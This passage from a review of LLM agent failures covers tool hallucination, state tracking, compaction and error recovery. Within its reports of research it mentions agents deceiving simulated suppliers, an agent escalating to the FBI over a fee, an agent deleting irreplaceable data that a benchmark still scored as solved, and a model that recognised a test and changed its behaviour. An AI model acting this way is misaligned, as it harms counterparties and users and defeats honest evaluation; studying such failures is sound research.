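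They then used reinforcement learning to train this model, which has 7 billion parameters and no thinking mode, on SynTool, a set of artificial tasks that require several tool calls. The model had to write out its reasoning before it acted. Its score on SynTool rose from 0.22 to 0.45, but its failure rate rose from 34.8% to 90.2% in the no-tool test and from 54.7% to 100% in the irrelevant-tool test. A general decline is an unlikely explanation, because the model's score on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, and its score on one instruction-following benchmark fell only slightly, from 62.4% to 59.8%.

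To test whether practice with tools had caused the increases, Yin and colleagues trained a model on GSM8K, a set of math word problems that involve no tools. Both failure rates also rose here as the model got better at math.

They also repeated the SynTool training without the written reasoning, using the same data, reward and settings. This time the failure rate rose only from 34.8% to 41.4% in the no-tool test and from 54.7% to 63.6% in the irrelevant-tool test. They conclude that reasoning drives the increase more than reinforcement learning itself does.

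Their remaining comparisons use existing models. They compare a standard model with one trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (distillation), a single model with its thinking mode on and off, and the standard and reasoning versions of a model family.

| Model | Comparison | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | standard → distilled | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | standard → distilled | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
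| Qwen3-8B | thinking off → on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | thinking off → on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B (2507) | standard → reasoning version | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| Qwen3-235B (2507) | standard → reasoning version | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek, 671B | V3 → R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi K2, 1T | standard → reasoning version | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

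### How far the result reaches

The rates rise in every comparison in the table, including those with models of up to a trillion parameters, though the effect looks smaller in large models. In the three pairs with the largest models, the rates rise by 2 to 9 percentage points, compared with 55 points for the 7B model after tool training with reasoning. All of these results come from one group using one test, and there seems to be no independent replication yet.

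Turning on a thinking mode has a much weaker effect than training. With 296 requests per test, the rise from 4.1% to 5.4% for Qwen3-8B amounts to four more bad answers. Of the four increases from turning on thinking, only the one from 36.2% to 56.8% is clearly larger than chance would produce, assuming the answers are independent samples. Studies of fabrication without tools also suggest that longer thinking is not the main cause. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about things that do not exist, reasoning models make up answers more often than other models, but a larger reasoning budget does not increase the rate. *HalluWorld* (2026) finds that thinking has a mixed effect on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It reduced errors about what the model could read directly, from 3.7% to 1.7% for Opus, but increased errors about causes and effects from 20.1% to 25.2%.

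The comparisons between trained models also have weaknesses. DeepSeek built the distilled Qwen model from a mathematics version of Qwen2.5, while the standard model in the table is the general-purpose Instruct version, so the two differ in more than reasoning. The matched SynTool experiment avoids this problem, but the model that reasoned before acting also learned the task much better, with a final score of 0.45 against 0.28 for the model that did not. Its higher failure rate may partly reflect how strongly training had reinforced tool calling. Yin and colleagues saved copies of the model throughout training, so it should be possible to test a copy that reasoned but had only reached 0.28. If its failure rate were already far above 41%, the case against reasoning would be stronger.

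The judge's instructions also count a direct answer to the question as a tool hallucination, even if the model never mentions a tool. Training on GSM8K rewards a model for always producing an answer, since every problem has one, and a model that does the same in the no-tool test will fail it. Making up the time of day is still a serious fault, but it is not an invented tool call. Without separate counts of direct answers and invented tool calls, the mathematics experiment cannot show how much of the increase involved tools.

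Yin and colleagues also looked for a cause by comparing the model's internal representations before and after training, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. After the mathematics training, similarity stayed above 0.9 for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in some layers for tool requests. They link this drop to the rise in failures. After the SynTool training, similarity fell to about 0.87 for both kinds of input, yet that model failed the no-tool test 90% of the time. A loss of similarity specific to tool requests therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and they acknowledge that they don't have a complete causal account.

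In the SynTool result, agent-specific training made a fault worse, which complicates the question of what repairs agent failures. The design of the tasks may explain this. Each task comes with the tools it requires, and the reward depends on the outcome, so the model never benefits from declining to make a call. Training on whole runs can only discourage mistakes that the model has a chance to make during those runs.

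Training can reduce the fault when it includes cases where the tool is missing. Yin and colleagues trained the SynTool-trained model on pairs of responses, teaching it to prefer responses that used the tool when it was available and admitted when it was missing. Failures fell from 90.2% to 55.8% in the no-tool test and from 100% to 71.4% in the irrelevant-tool test, but the SynTool score also dropped, from 0.45 to 0.34. Telling the model in the prompt to use only the tools provided had hardly any effect, reducing failures in the no-tool test only to 87.5%.

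Yin and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness as unavoidable, but one experiment can't establish that. The preference training undid about 60% of the rise in failures and about half of the gain on SynTool. They did not try mixing unanswerable requests into the reinforcement learning, where the model could practise both skills together.

### Deliberate and reactive tool use

Yu and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about reasoning. During reinforcement learning with a code interpreter, their agents became either reactive, thinking briefly and calling the tool often, or deliberate, thinking longer and calling it less. More than 70% of the deliberate agents' calls succeeded, a far higher share than for the reactive agents, and the strongest models were consistently deliberate. Yu and colleagues did not assign otherwise identical models to the two patterns, so the stronger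 models may have been better at both thinking and writing code. Still, working out a program before running it plausibly leads to fewer errors.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different decisions. Yu and colleagues always supplied a working tool that suited the task, and their success rate covers only the calls a model made. In Yin and colleagues' tests, there is no good call to make. Thinking can improve the content of a call without making a model more likely to refrain when it should not call anything. The SynTool-trained model shows both effects. It became better at using the tools it had but worse at reporting when it had none.

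Reasoning models can also call tools too rarely. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, a reasoning model stopped using its code interpreter even though the reward included a bonus for tool calls. Once a model no longer calls a tool in any of its attempts at a problem, the bonus doesn't favor one attempt over another, so reinforcement learning can't strengthen tool use. Imitation training restored the model's tool use, but the model then performed only as well as one that had started without long reasoning. Yu and colleagues report that such models do use search engines when a question exceeds their knowledge.

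A habit of answering without outside help may explain both why models call tools too rarely and why they invent tool output. An answer produced this way may well be right for a mathematics problem, but it is a fabrication when the user asks for a restaurant's address. Not all reasoning models have this habit. *From Proof to Program* (2025) finds that the thinking models GPT-5, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran code on about 50% more problems than non-thinking models did.

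Tools can make a model perform worse if it has not been trained to use them. In tests by Yu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 63.3% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition without tools, but only 17.9% with tools and a prompt for using them. After imitation and reinforcement learning on tool use, a model built from it solved 72.6% with tools. The original model could already solve most of these problems without tools, so it lacked practice with the tool rather than mathematical ability.

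## Losing track of state over a long run

A robot that reaches to where a stapler used to be has made a valid decision based on outdated information. Agents on long tasks make many mistakes like this. An agent's state is whatever it must know about the task and the environment to act correctly now, such as which files it has already changed, which orders are on their way, or which of a user's requests are still open.

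Suppose an agent runs a vending machine. On Monday it orders 60 cans of cola, and the supplier confirms delivery for Thursday. If the harness deletes old messages to save space, the confirmation may be gone by Wednesday, and the agent may order another 60. Even if the confirmation is still in context, the model may overlook it among hundreds of other messages and reorder. The agent may also note on Thursday morning that the cans have arrived, although the truck comes in the afternoon. Later steps then rely on the agent's own false note in the context.

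These causes need different remedies. Better notes or a longer context can keep the confirmation available, but they don't help a model that overlooks what it can already read, and a better memory could make the false note last longer.

### The arithmetic of compounding errors

Small error rates matter a great deal over a long run. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. Setting this equal to a success rate $s$ and solving for the number of steps gives

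$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

At a success rate of $s = 0.5$, a per-step accuracy of 0.99 gives 69 steps and 0.999 gives 693. The two agents would score almost the same on a single-step test, but the second can handle tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that slow progress on short tests can hide rapid progress on long tasks.

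The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that mistakes are independent, and that the agent never repairs one. Qi and colleagues found that real agents often do repair their mistakes. Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration, and accuracy was not constant in their own experiments.

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a similar model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task, instead of for each step. If $H$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, it completes a task of length $t$ with probability $2^{-t/H}$. The length it completes 80% of the time should then be 32% of $H$, because $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5 \approx 0.32$. Kwa and colleagues measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ratio is 25%, which is reasonably close to 32% given how noisy the estimates are.

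*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a post by a co-author of METR's time-horizon paper, accepts that random failures are part of the explanation but disputes that they occur at a constant rate. The failure rate researchers fit to the data falls as the task goes on. The post also warns that human minutes may not be proportional to agent steps, and that simple versions of the model can't explain why an agent's time horizon differs between domains. Ord has since accepted that the rate probably falls. If so, agents are less reliable on short tasks than the constant-rate model predicts from their 50% horizon, and more reliable on very long ones.

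The average failure rate can fall over time even if agents don't get better as they work, because runs on harder tasks tend to fail sooner. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of failing each minute on half of its tasks and a 0.5% chance on the other half, so the average is 2.75%. After an hour, about 5% of the runs on the hard tasks are still going, compared with 74% on the easy ones. The average failure rate among the remaining runs is now about 0.8% per minute, although the rate on each task hasn't changed.

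For the same reason, an agent could become more likely to make errors as each run goes on, even while the overall error rate falls. To check for this, researchers need a task in which every step is equally hard.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues designed such a task. They argue that many failures on long tasks are failures of execution, in which a model makes mistakes while carrying out a plan it already has. To isolate execution, they gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In the simplest version, each turn names one word, and the model has to add that word's number to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −40, the correct totals after those two turns are 12 and −28. The model needs no outside knowledge or planning, and the only state it must track is the latest total.

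The models first had to answer without thinking. All but the two smallest, which have 4 billion parameters, were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would do about as well.

However, individual updates became less accurate as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline reflects new mistakes, not errors carried over from earlier totals.

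Models remained almost perfectly accurate when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they added given numbers to a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The task seems hard because models must keep the total up to date while doing something else.

The decline could come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlling what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any drop from turn 1 with an error-free history is due to the length of the context. Any further drop when the history is just as long but contains more errors is due to those errors, an effect called self-conditioning.

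Sinha and colleagues found that models became less accurate both as the context grew longer and as it contained more errors, but only the first effect shrank in larger models. The largest models they tested without thinking (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but became less accurate when the history contained more errors. The researchers suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text may treat a series of wrong totals as a pattern to continue, and that larger models are better at picking up patterns.

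With thinking turned on, Qwen3 models showed no self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable regardless of how many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. This is the clearest case of reasoning repairing an agent failure, since the task stayed the same and the models had no special training for it.

Thinking also increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Without written reasoning, neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Kimi K2 could add more than six numbers at once with at least 80% accuracy. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Newer models have replaced all of these.

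### Why thinking might help

Sinha and colleagues give two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for a correct answer rather than a likely continuation. Or removing the models' reasoning from earlier turns may help them approach each new turn independently. Sinha and colleagues also read the reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

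Neither explanation has been tested in isolation. The Qwen3 models use the same weights with thinking on and off, and they self-condition when it is off. Reinforcement learning alone therefore can't be enough to prevent self-conditioning, though its effect might appear only when the model thinks. Sinha and colleagues also prompted models without a thinking mode to reason step by step, and injected errors still made them less accurate. But these models stopped reasoning when their earlier reasoning was removed from the context, so it was left in. They therefore differed from the thinking models in both their training and what their context contained.

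A harness can also reduce self-conditioning by deleting earlier turns. When Sinha and colleagues showed Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns, it kept the total correct for longer, and a shorter window worked better. Deleting turns requires no change to the model, but it suits the running sum unusually well because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. A coding agent that could read only its last five steps might lose the user's request.

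Asking the models to check their work was less successful. Gemma models became more accurate at first, but the checks filled the context, and accuracy then collapsed sooner than it did without them. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved. They often overthought the problem and made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself. More reasoning does not always help, even on a task where thinking helps so much.

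### What the running sum leaves out

In the running-sum task, a model that adds the right number to a wrong total gets full credit for that turn. Thinking stopped old errors from causing new ones, but this measure doesn't show whether the model corrected the total. An agent that wrongly believes a delivery has arrived has to find and correct that belief if every later decision depends on it, even when it makes no new errors.

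The task also supplies every fact the model needs, and only the total changes. A real agent must discover much of its state by calling tools, and customers, suppliers or other programs may change the environment between its steps. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also note that a real task can have several correct plans and that training on a specific task might change the results.

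They also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic settings, searching annotated failures from three agent benchmarks for runs in which an agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning occurs in about 48% of failures on ALFWorld (a text simulation of household tasks), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 20% on GAIA (questions that require tools such as web search).

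These estimates are much weaker evidence than the injected-error experiment. An agent may repeat a mistake because it never had the knowledge to avoid it, and nobody reran these tasks with the mistakes removed from the history. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* also suggests that the evidence will probably contradict simple accounts of self-conditioning, just as it contradicts a constant failure rate, although a more sophisticated account might still explain much of why long tasks are hard.

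### Running a simulated business

Business simulations test state tracking over much longer runs. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent could email suppliers, restock the machine and set prices. At each step, the agent could read at most the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save information in a notepad and two searchable databases.

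The individual jobs are easy, and some agents did well on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with a net worth of $2,218 and o3-mini, an early reasoning model, with $907, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model had runs that collapsed, usually after the agent read an expected delivery date in a supplier's email and assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived. They often came later in the day, so the attempt to restock the machine failed.

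In one Claude run, the agent mistook goods in transit for goods delivered. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agent decided to close the business and then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as theft. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent made the same mistake. Later, it described its tool calls in ordinary text for about 1,300 messages instead of making them. o3-mini formed the false belief even though it is a reasoning model, but a single run can't show whether reasoning makes such beliefs less common.

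Backlund and Petersson conclude that a growing context can't be the only cause of the collapses. They compared the day each of nine models stopped selling with the day its context filled up, and found a correlation of only 0.17. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but would have needed 111 days to fill its context, the correlation is 0.81. Neither correlation is strong evidence about the cause, because models that use more messages per day take fewer days both to fill their context and to reach the end of the run.

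Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued selling for an average of 51 days after its context had filled up, so its performance did not collapse while the context was growing. However, once the context was full, the harness discarded the oldest messages, so missing facts could have caused some of the later collapses even if context length was not the problem.

A larger context can also make an agent perform worse. Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with context limits of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it performed worse when it could read more of its history. This is only suggestive, because there were five runs per setting and the results varied widely between runs. But it fits the explanation in *FoldAct* (2025), a paper on training search agents, that important information gets buried in noise when a harness keeps adding everything to the context.

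Models have improved a great deal since then. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which lasts a simulated year, GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into $15,515 on average. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, but this figure does not come from a person playing the simulation. Newer models do not always earn more. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Claude Opus 5's $11,182.

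These balances are a poor measure of state tracking, because they also depend on bargaining and honesty. Andon Labs found that all three of the new models in that test deceived suppliers, for example by inventing price histories or keeping goods they had not paid for. An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can also affect its balance. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected that customers' complaints were part of a test, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, which can reduce earnings even when an agent tracks state correctly.

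### Where current agents still lose track

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes what goes wrong in more detail. Its agents run 20 vending machines from a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Ordered goods take three days to reach the warehouse, and each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. The agents can query stock and sales records and keep a notebook, which remains available when the harness shortens the rest of the context.

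Five models each ran three times at their highest reasoning settings. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with 309,000 yuan on average, compared with 211,000 for a simple program that follows fixed inventory rules. The other four (GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3) finished with between 92,000 and 148,000, and none of their 12 runs beat the program.

Some of the mistakes concern basic facts about stock. On day 170 of one run, Kimi K3 tried to send products to seven sites, and the simulator rejected all 49 allocations because the warehouse did not have enough of those products. The agent had seen that the warehouse held 4,701 units in total but had never checked the count for each product, so the missing fact had not dropped out of its context. In another run, Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that had not sold for weeks, although the warehouse already held more than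 2,000.

An agent can also correct a mistake without remembering the correction. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four sites when the warehouse held only three in total. After the simulator rejected this, the agent sent the three units to one site. Five days later it attempted the same four allocations and made the same correction. We can't tell from Shi and colleagues' description whether the earlier rejection had left the context or the model had overlooked it.

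In 13 of the 15 runs, the agents' assets also grew more slowly per day between days 136 and 165 than between days 16 and 45. Shi and colleagues caution that changes in demand and stock could explain this, so the slowdown does not prove that the agents lost track of more as time passed. They did not test the same models with less reasoning, so their results show that agents still make these mistakes at high reasoning settings, but not how many mistakes the reasoning prevented.

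### Summaries written by trained and untrained models

When the context fills up, many harnesses ask the model to summarise its work so far, then continue from the summary. This is called compaction. If the summary omits a fact, reasoning can't restore it from the remaining text. At best, the model can infer that something is missing and look it up again.

*T1* (2026), a paper on training agents for command-line tasks, reports a failure in compaction, the step that summarises an agent's history to save context. The requested summary length did not fit the context budget, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The harness then kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents began repeating work they had already finished, the average run grew from 22 to 30 turns, and more runs reached their time limit. Penalising long runs during training would not have fixed this, because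 the agents would still have lacked the missing history.

Even when compaction works, an agent's success can depend on the quality of the summary. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested GLM-4.7-Flash on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. The agent solved 49.0% of the tasks with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50.5% with its own and 55.5% with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the summarising models differ in many other ways.

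They then trained two models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, in which each model had to write its own summaries and continue from them. When a run succeeded, they rewarded both the model's actions and its summaries. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified (SWE) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (TB), a set of difficult command-line tasks.

| Training and test conditions | GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE | GLM-4.7-Flash, TB | GLM-4.5-Air, SWE | GLM-4.5-Air, TB |
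|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training, no summaries | 47.3 | 14.6 | 57.8 | 18.0 |
| No additional training, summaries in the test | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Trained without summaries, none in the test | 52.5 | 16.9 | 58.3 | 20.2 |
| Trained without summaries, summaries in the test | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| Trained with summaries, but not on writing them | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
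| Trained with summaries and on writing them | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

Adding compaction to the harness without training the model gave mixed results, from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 3. Ordinary agent training did not reliably prepare a model to use summaries. After such training, turning on compaction lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's score by more than 4 points on each benchmark, while GLM-4.5-Air gained 3 to 4 points.

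Training with compaction produced the best result in every column, scoring 4.9 to 6.7 points higher than the untrained models with the same kind of compaction. Part of that gain comes from practice at the tasks rather than from better memory. The last two rows differ only in whether training also adjusted how the model wrote its summaries, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the summaries' effect. Training the summaries added 4.5 and 7.8 points on Terminal-Bench but less than 2 points on SWE-bench, or fewer than four of the 200 tasks.

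When training included the summaries, they became longer and more detailed, while those of the GLM-4.5-Air model without this part of the training became shorter. The fully trained model made fewer tool calls than the untrained one when both used compaction. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that it had less need to explore the same files again after a summary, the opposite of what happened in the broken *T1* runs.

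A longer context window did not match this result. Li and colleagues trained another copy of GLM-4.5-Air without compaction but with a window of 160,000 tokens, twice the usual size. It solved 64.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 66.4% for the copy trained with compaction. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since up to three compactions allowed the latter to process as many as 320,000 tokens in total. When the copy trained with compaction used the long window without summaries, it solved only 61.8%. The full history contained more information, but this copy had been trained to work from summaries. These experiments show that agent-specific training can improve a model's memory over a long run, but none included a copy trained only on reasoning, so they do not show whether reasoning training could do the same.

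## Misreading feedback and failing to recover from mistakes

An agent can have every earlier result in its context and still overlook the latest one, misunderstand it, or understand it and carry on as before. These faults look alike from the outside because in each case the agent receives feedback about a problem and the run still fails.

One error message can lead to all of these failures. Suppose an agent is building a software project and the build command stops with the message `No space left on device`.

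- *The agent doesn't look at the result.* It sends the build command and the next few commands together, assumes that the build worked, and writes instructions for a program that doesn't exist.
- *It misreads the result.* It takes "space" to mean memory and changes the build settings to use less of it, while the disk stays full.
- *It reads the result correctly but doesn't change its plan.* It writes in its thought that the disk is full, then runs the same build command again.
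- *It changes its plan but can't undo the damage.* It deletes the largest directory on the disk, and the build succeeds. Then it finds that the directory held the only copy of an experiment.

The deletion is a real case from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026). An agent received this message and cleared the largest directory it could find, destroying weeks of computation. The benchmark still counted the task as solved.

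Better reasoning might well stop an agent from confusing disk space with memory. It is less clear that better reasoning would make an agent wait for output or drop a failed plan, and it can't restore a directory the agent has already deleted.

### Root errors and their consequences

Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs: 1,851 on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench (which they call computer use), 565 on software repairs from SWE-bench and its variants, and 102 on bioinformatics questions. The command-line and software runs came from five 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so current agents may do better.

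A step counts as a mistake if the agent commits to a decision that changes something, the decision is wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and it leads away from a solution. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was. Gemini 3.1 Pro then sorted the 6,967 mistakes in the command-line and software runs into ten families and judged whether each was a root error or a consequence of an earlier one. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

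| Family | Share of all mistakes | Root errors within the family | Share of all root errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 45.1% | 35% | 35% |
| Planning | 24.0% | 46% | 24% |
| Reasoning | 10.8% | 69% | 16% |
| Tool and environment | 6.9% | 75% | 11% |
| Metacognition | 4.3% | 19% | 2% |
| Termination | 2.7% | 62% | 4% |
| Verification | 2.6% | 43% | 2% |
| Perception | 1.5% | 51% | 2% |
| Memory | 1.2% | 74% | 2% |
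| Output | 0.9% | 68% | 1% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that the most common mistakes mostly result from earlier ones. Rejected commands and repeated actions make up much of the action family, and about two-thirds of that family follows from an earlier error, such as a false assumption about which software the machine has. A developer who set priorities by counting visible mistakes would therefore spend too much effort on fixing commands.

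But the action family is so large that it still contains more root errors than any other. The pattern is clearer for first mistakes, which in the runs that went wrong were most often in reasoning or planning. These made up slightly less than half of cases (46%), compared with 24% for action. As with Qi and colleagues' labels, we can't tell the remedy from the name of the family.

The study doesn't establish how often each fault in the disk example occurs, because its scheme spreads them across several families and the finer categories are unreliable. The perception family accounts for only 1.5% of mistakes, but this may undercount misreading. Confusing disk space with memory could count as perception or as a misdiagnosed cause, which belongs to reasoning. Rerunning the build could be a repeated action (action) or a failure to adapt (metacognition), and the deletion is a destructive action.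 A second model agreed reasonably well with Gemini on families (0.66) and root errors (0.64), but poorly on the finer categories (0.30).

### Noticing a mistake and recovering from it

Agents recovered from a first mistake, meaning they still solved the task, in 30.5% of the runs that contained one. In 38.5% of these runs they never acknowledged the mistake in their later reasoning, and in 72.6% they kept acting without correcting it. In 13.7% they neither acknowledged nor corrected the mistake, and failed the task. When agents did notice a mistake, an error message had usually alerted them. They caught one without such help in only about one run in seven.

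Noticing a mistake and recovering from it are almost unrelated. Software agents missed their first mistake in 76% of cases, yet solved the task 72% of the time. Command-line agents usually noticed theirs, but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the environment. A software project often has tests, and a failing test exposes a mistake that the agent didn't catch by reasoning, as the December test did in the invoice run. A passing test then confirms the repair. On many command-line tasks, nothing confirms that a repair has worked, so an agent can notice a mistake and still fail to recover from it.

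Within each kind of task, noticing a mistake made almost no difference to recovery. Software agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they noticed (slightly above the 72% for all runs, presumably because the judges could not assess noticing in every run). Command-line agents recovered 18% of the time if they noticed and 16% if they didn't. Because most of the noticing happened on command-line tasks, where recovery is rare anyway, pooling the two kinds of task misleadingly makes noticing look harmful. By a rough calculation from the published rates, agents that noticed recovered about a quarter of the time, and those that didn't recovered nearly half the time.

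Feedback is a plausible explanation, and it fits older evidence. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, cites a well-known finding that models do not reliably improve their answers when they review them without outside information, and can make them worse. But Rahman and colleagues did not run the same tasks with and without feedback, and the tasks differ in other ways. Their counts imply that software agents solved about 76% of tasks when labellers found no mistake, barely more than the 72% they solved after making one. Either the tests caught almost every mistake or the mistakes were small. For command-line agents the figures were about 50% and 19%, so their mistakes seem to have mattered far more.

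Rahman and colleagues also argue that the harness matters little to recovery, because the same pattern appears in all four harnesses they examined. But only one of the four, mini-SWE-agent, worked on both software and command-line tasks, so the effects of harness and task are hard to separate. They describe their findings on recovery and on the contrast between tasks as directional.

All of these figures leave out the roughly 43% of failed runs in which labellers found no single step where the run went wrong. In those runs, the agent may have explored too little or made several weak choices, none of them clearly a mistake at the time. The study also found that about 84% of failed software and command-line runs end on a step that looks correct, but runs with no labelled mistake inflate that figure because they count automatically. Without them, the share is roughly 70%.

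### Why wrong steps cluster

Mistakes in these runs cluster. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps after a correct step are wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. On command-line tasks, the figures are 5.3% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues describe this as errors spreading, with one wrong step making the next 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong.

It is tempting to read this as cause and effect, but differences between runs could produce the same numbers. Suppose that no mistake ever influences another. In 92% of runs, the task suits the agent and 1% of its steps are wrong. In the other 8%, the task is beyond it and half of its steps are wrong. If all runs are equally long, the chance that a step is wrong after a wrong one is

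$$\frac{0.92 \times 0.01^2 + 0.08 \times 0.5^2}{0.92 \times 0.01 + 0.08 \times 0.5} \approx 0.41,$$

and the chance that it is wrong after a correct one is

$$\frac{0.92 \times 0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.08 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.92 \times 0.99 + 0.08 \times 0.5} \approx 0.03.$$

These are almost exactly the figures for software engineering. In this example, a wrong step is a sign that the agent is probably working on one of the hard tasks, but the step itself causes nothing.

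Real runs surely contain some of both. An agent that builds on a false belief will make further mistakes because of it, and the experiment that injected errors into the running-sum task shows that self-conditioning can occur. Labelling could also add to the clustering, because an agent often needs several steps to carry out one bad decision, and a labeller may mark each step as wrong.

Gemini's judgements offer some evidence that mistakes lead to later mistakes. The share of mistakes judged to be root errors falls from 58% in the first third of a run to 46% in the middle third and 39% in the last. But a late mistake has more earlier mistakes that a judge could blame for it, so part of the fall may come from the method. A better test would replace a wrong step with a correct one, continue the run from there many times, and compare how often later steps are wrong with and without the correction.

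### Tools that fail without an error message

Experiments that break a tool on purpose can show how agents respond to bad feedback. In PlanBench-XL, their collection of retail tasks, Liu and colleagues replaced tools that a task depended on but always left at least one way to solve the task. Some replacements returned a clear error, while others returned a useless value without warning, such as "tuna" as the status of a refund.

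Agents passed a silently wrong value on as an input to a later call in 42.2% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 55.9%, but agents never passed on an error message this way. In separate tests of each kind of failure, silent failures lowered accuracy the most. Even after a clear error, some agents kept looking for tools that would use the failed tool's output, as if it had produced something.

Recovery became much harder when the remaining route was long. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks with all tools working, about 30% with a single route left, and 11.4% when that route was the longest one. Liu and colleagues then tried telling agents to keep exploring, up to five times, whenever they were about to finish with a wrong answer. Most models gained less than 5 percentage points. These small gains suggest that running out of time was not the main problem, though giving an agent more steps is not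 the same as improving its reasoning within each step.

Even when all tools worked, agents still drifted, meaning that they made some progress, then left every path to the answer and never returned. In 78.0% of the useless calls examined in failed runs, the agent had already found a tool that would have helped. Agents tended to pick tools from their most recent searches, while the useful one often came from an earlier search. Poor memory does not fully explain the drift, because after an agent had drifted, a useful tool appeared again in its recent search results in 42.5% of cases.

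Liu and colleagues also report that only 3.0% of failures were cases of "weak recovery", in which the agent made progress again after a useless call but still failed. They infer that agents rarely recover, but the figure can't establish this because it leaves out runs in which an agent drifted, recovered and then solved the task.

Current models have similar trouble in business software. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a test environment in which agents talk to a simulated user and handle refunds, bookings or insurance claims. A program checks the final state of the database, so agents get no credit for a polite closing message. The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 66.5% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3%, less than the older GPT-5.4 at 65.4%, so progress elsewhere does not always carry over to these tasks.

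On average, 79.9% of each model's failures fell into a class called "Tool Usage". This class covers cases where an agent fails to recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search, including cases where it continues as if the action had worked. In the disk example, such an agent would write instructions for a program it never built.

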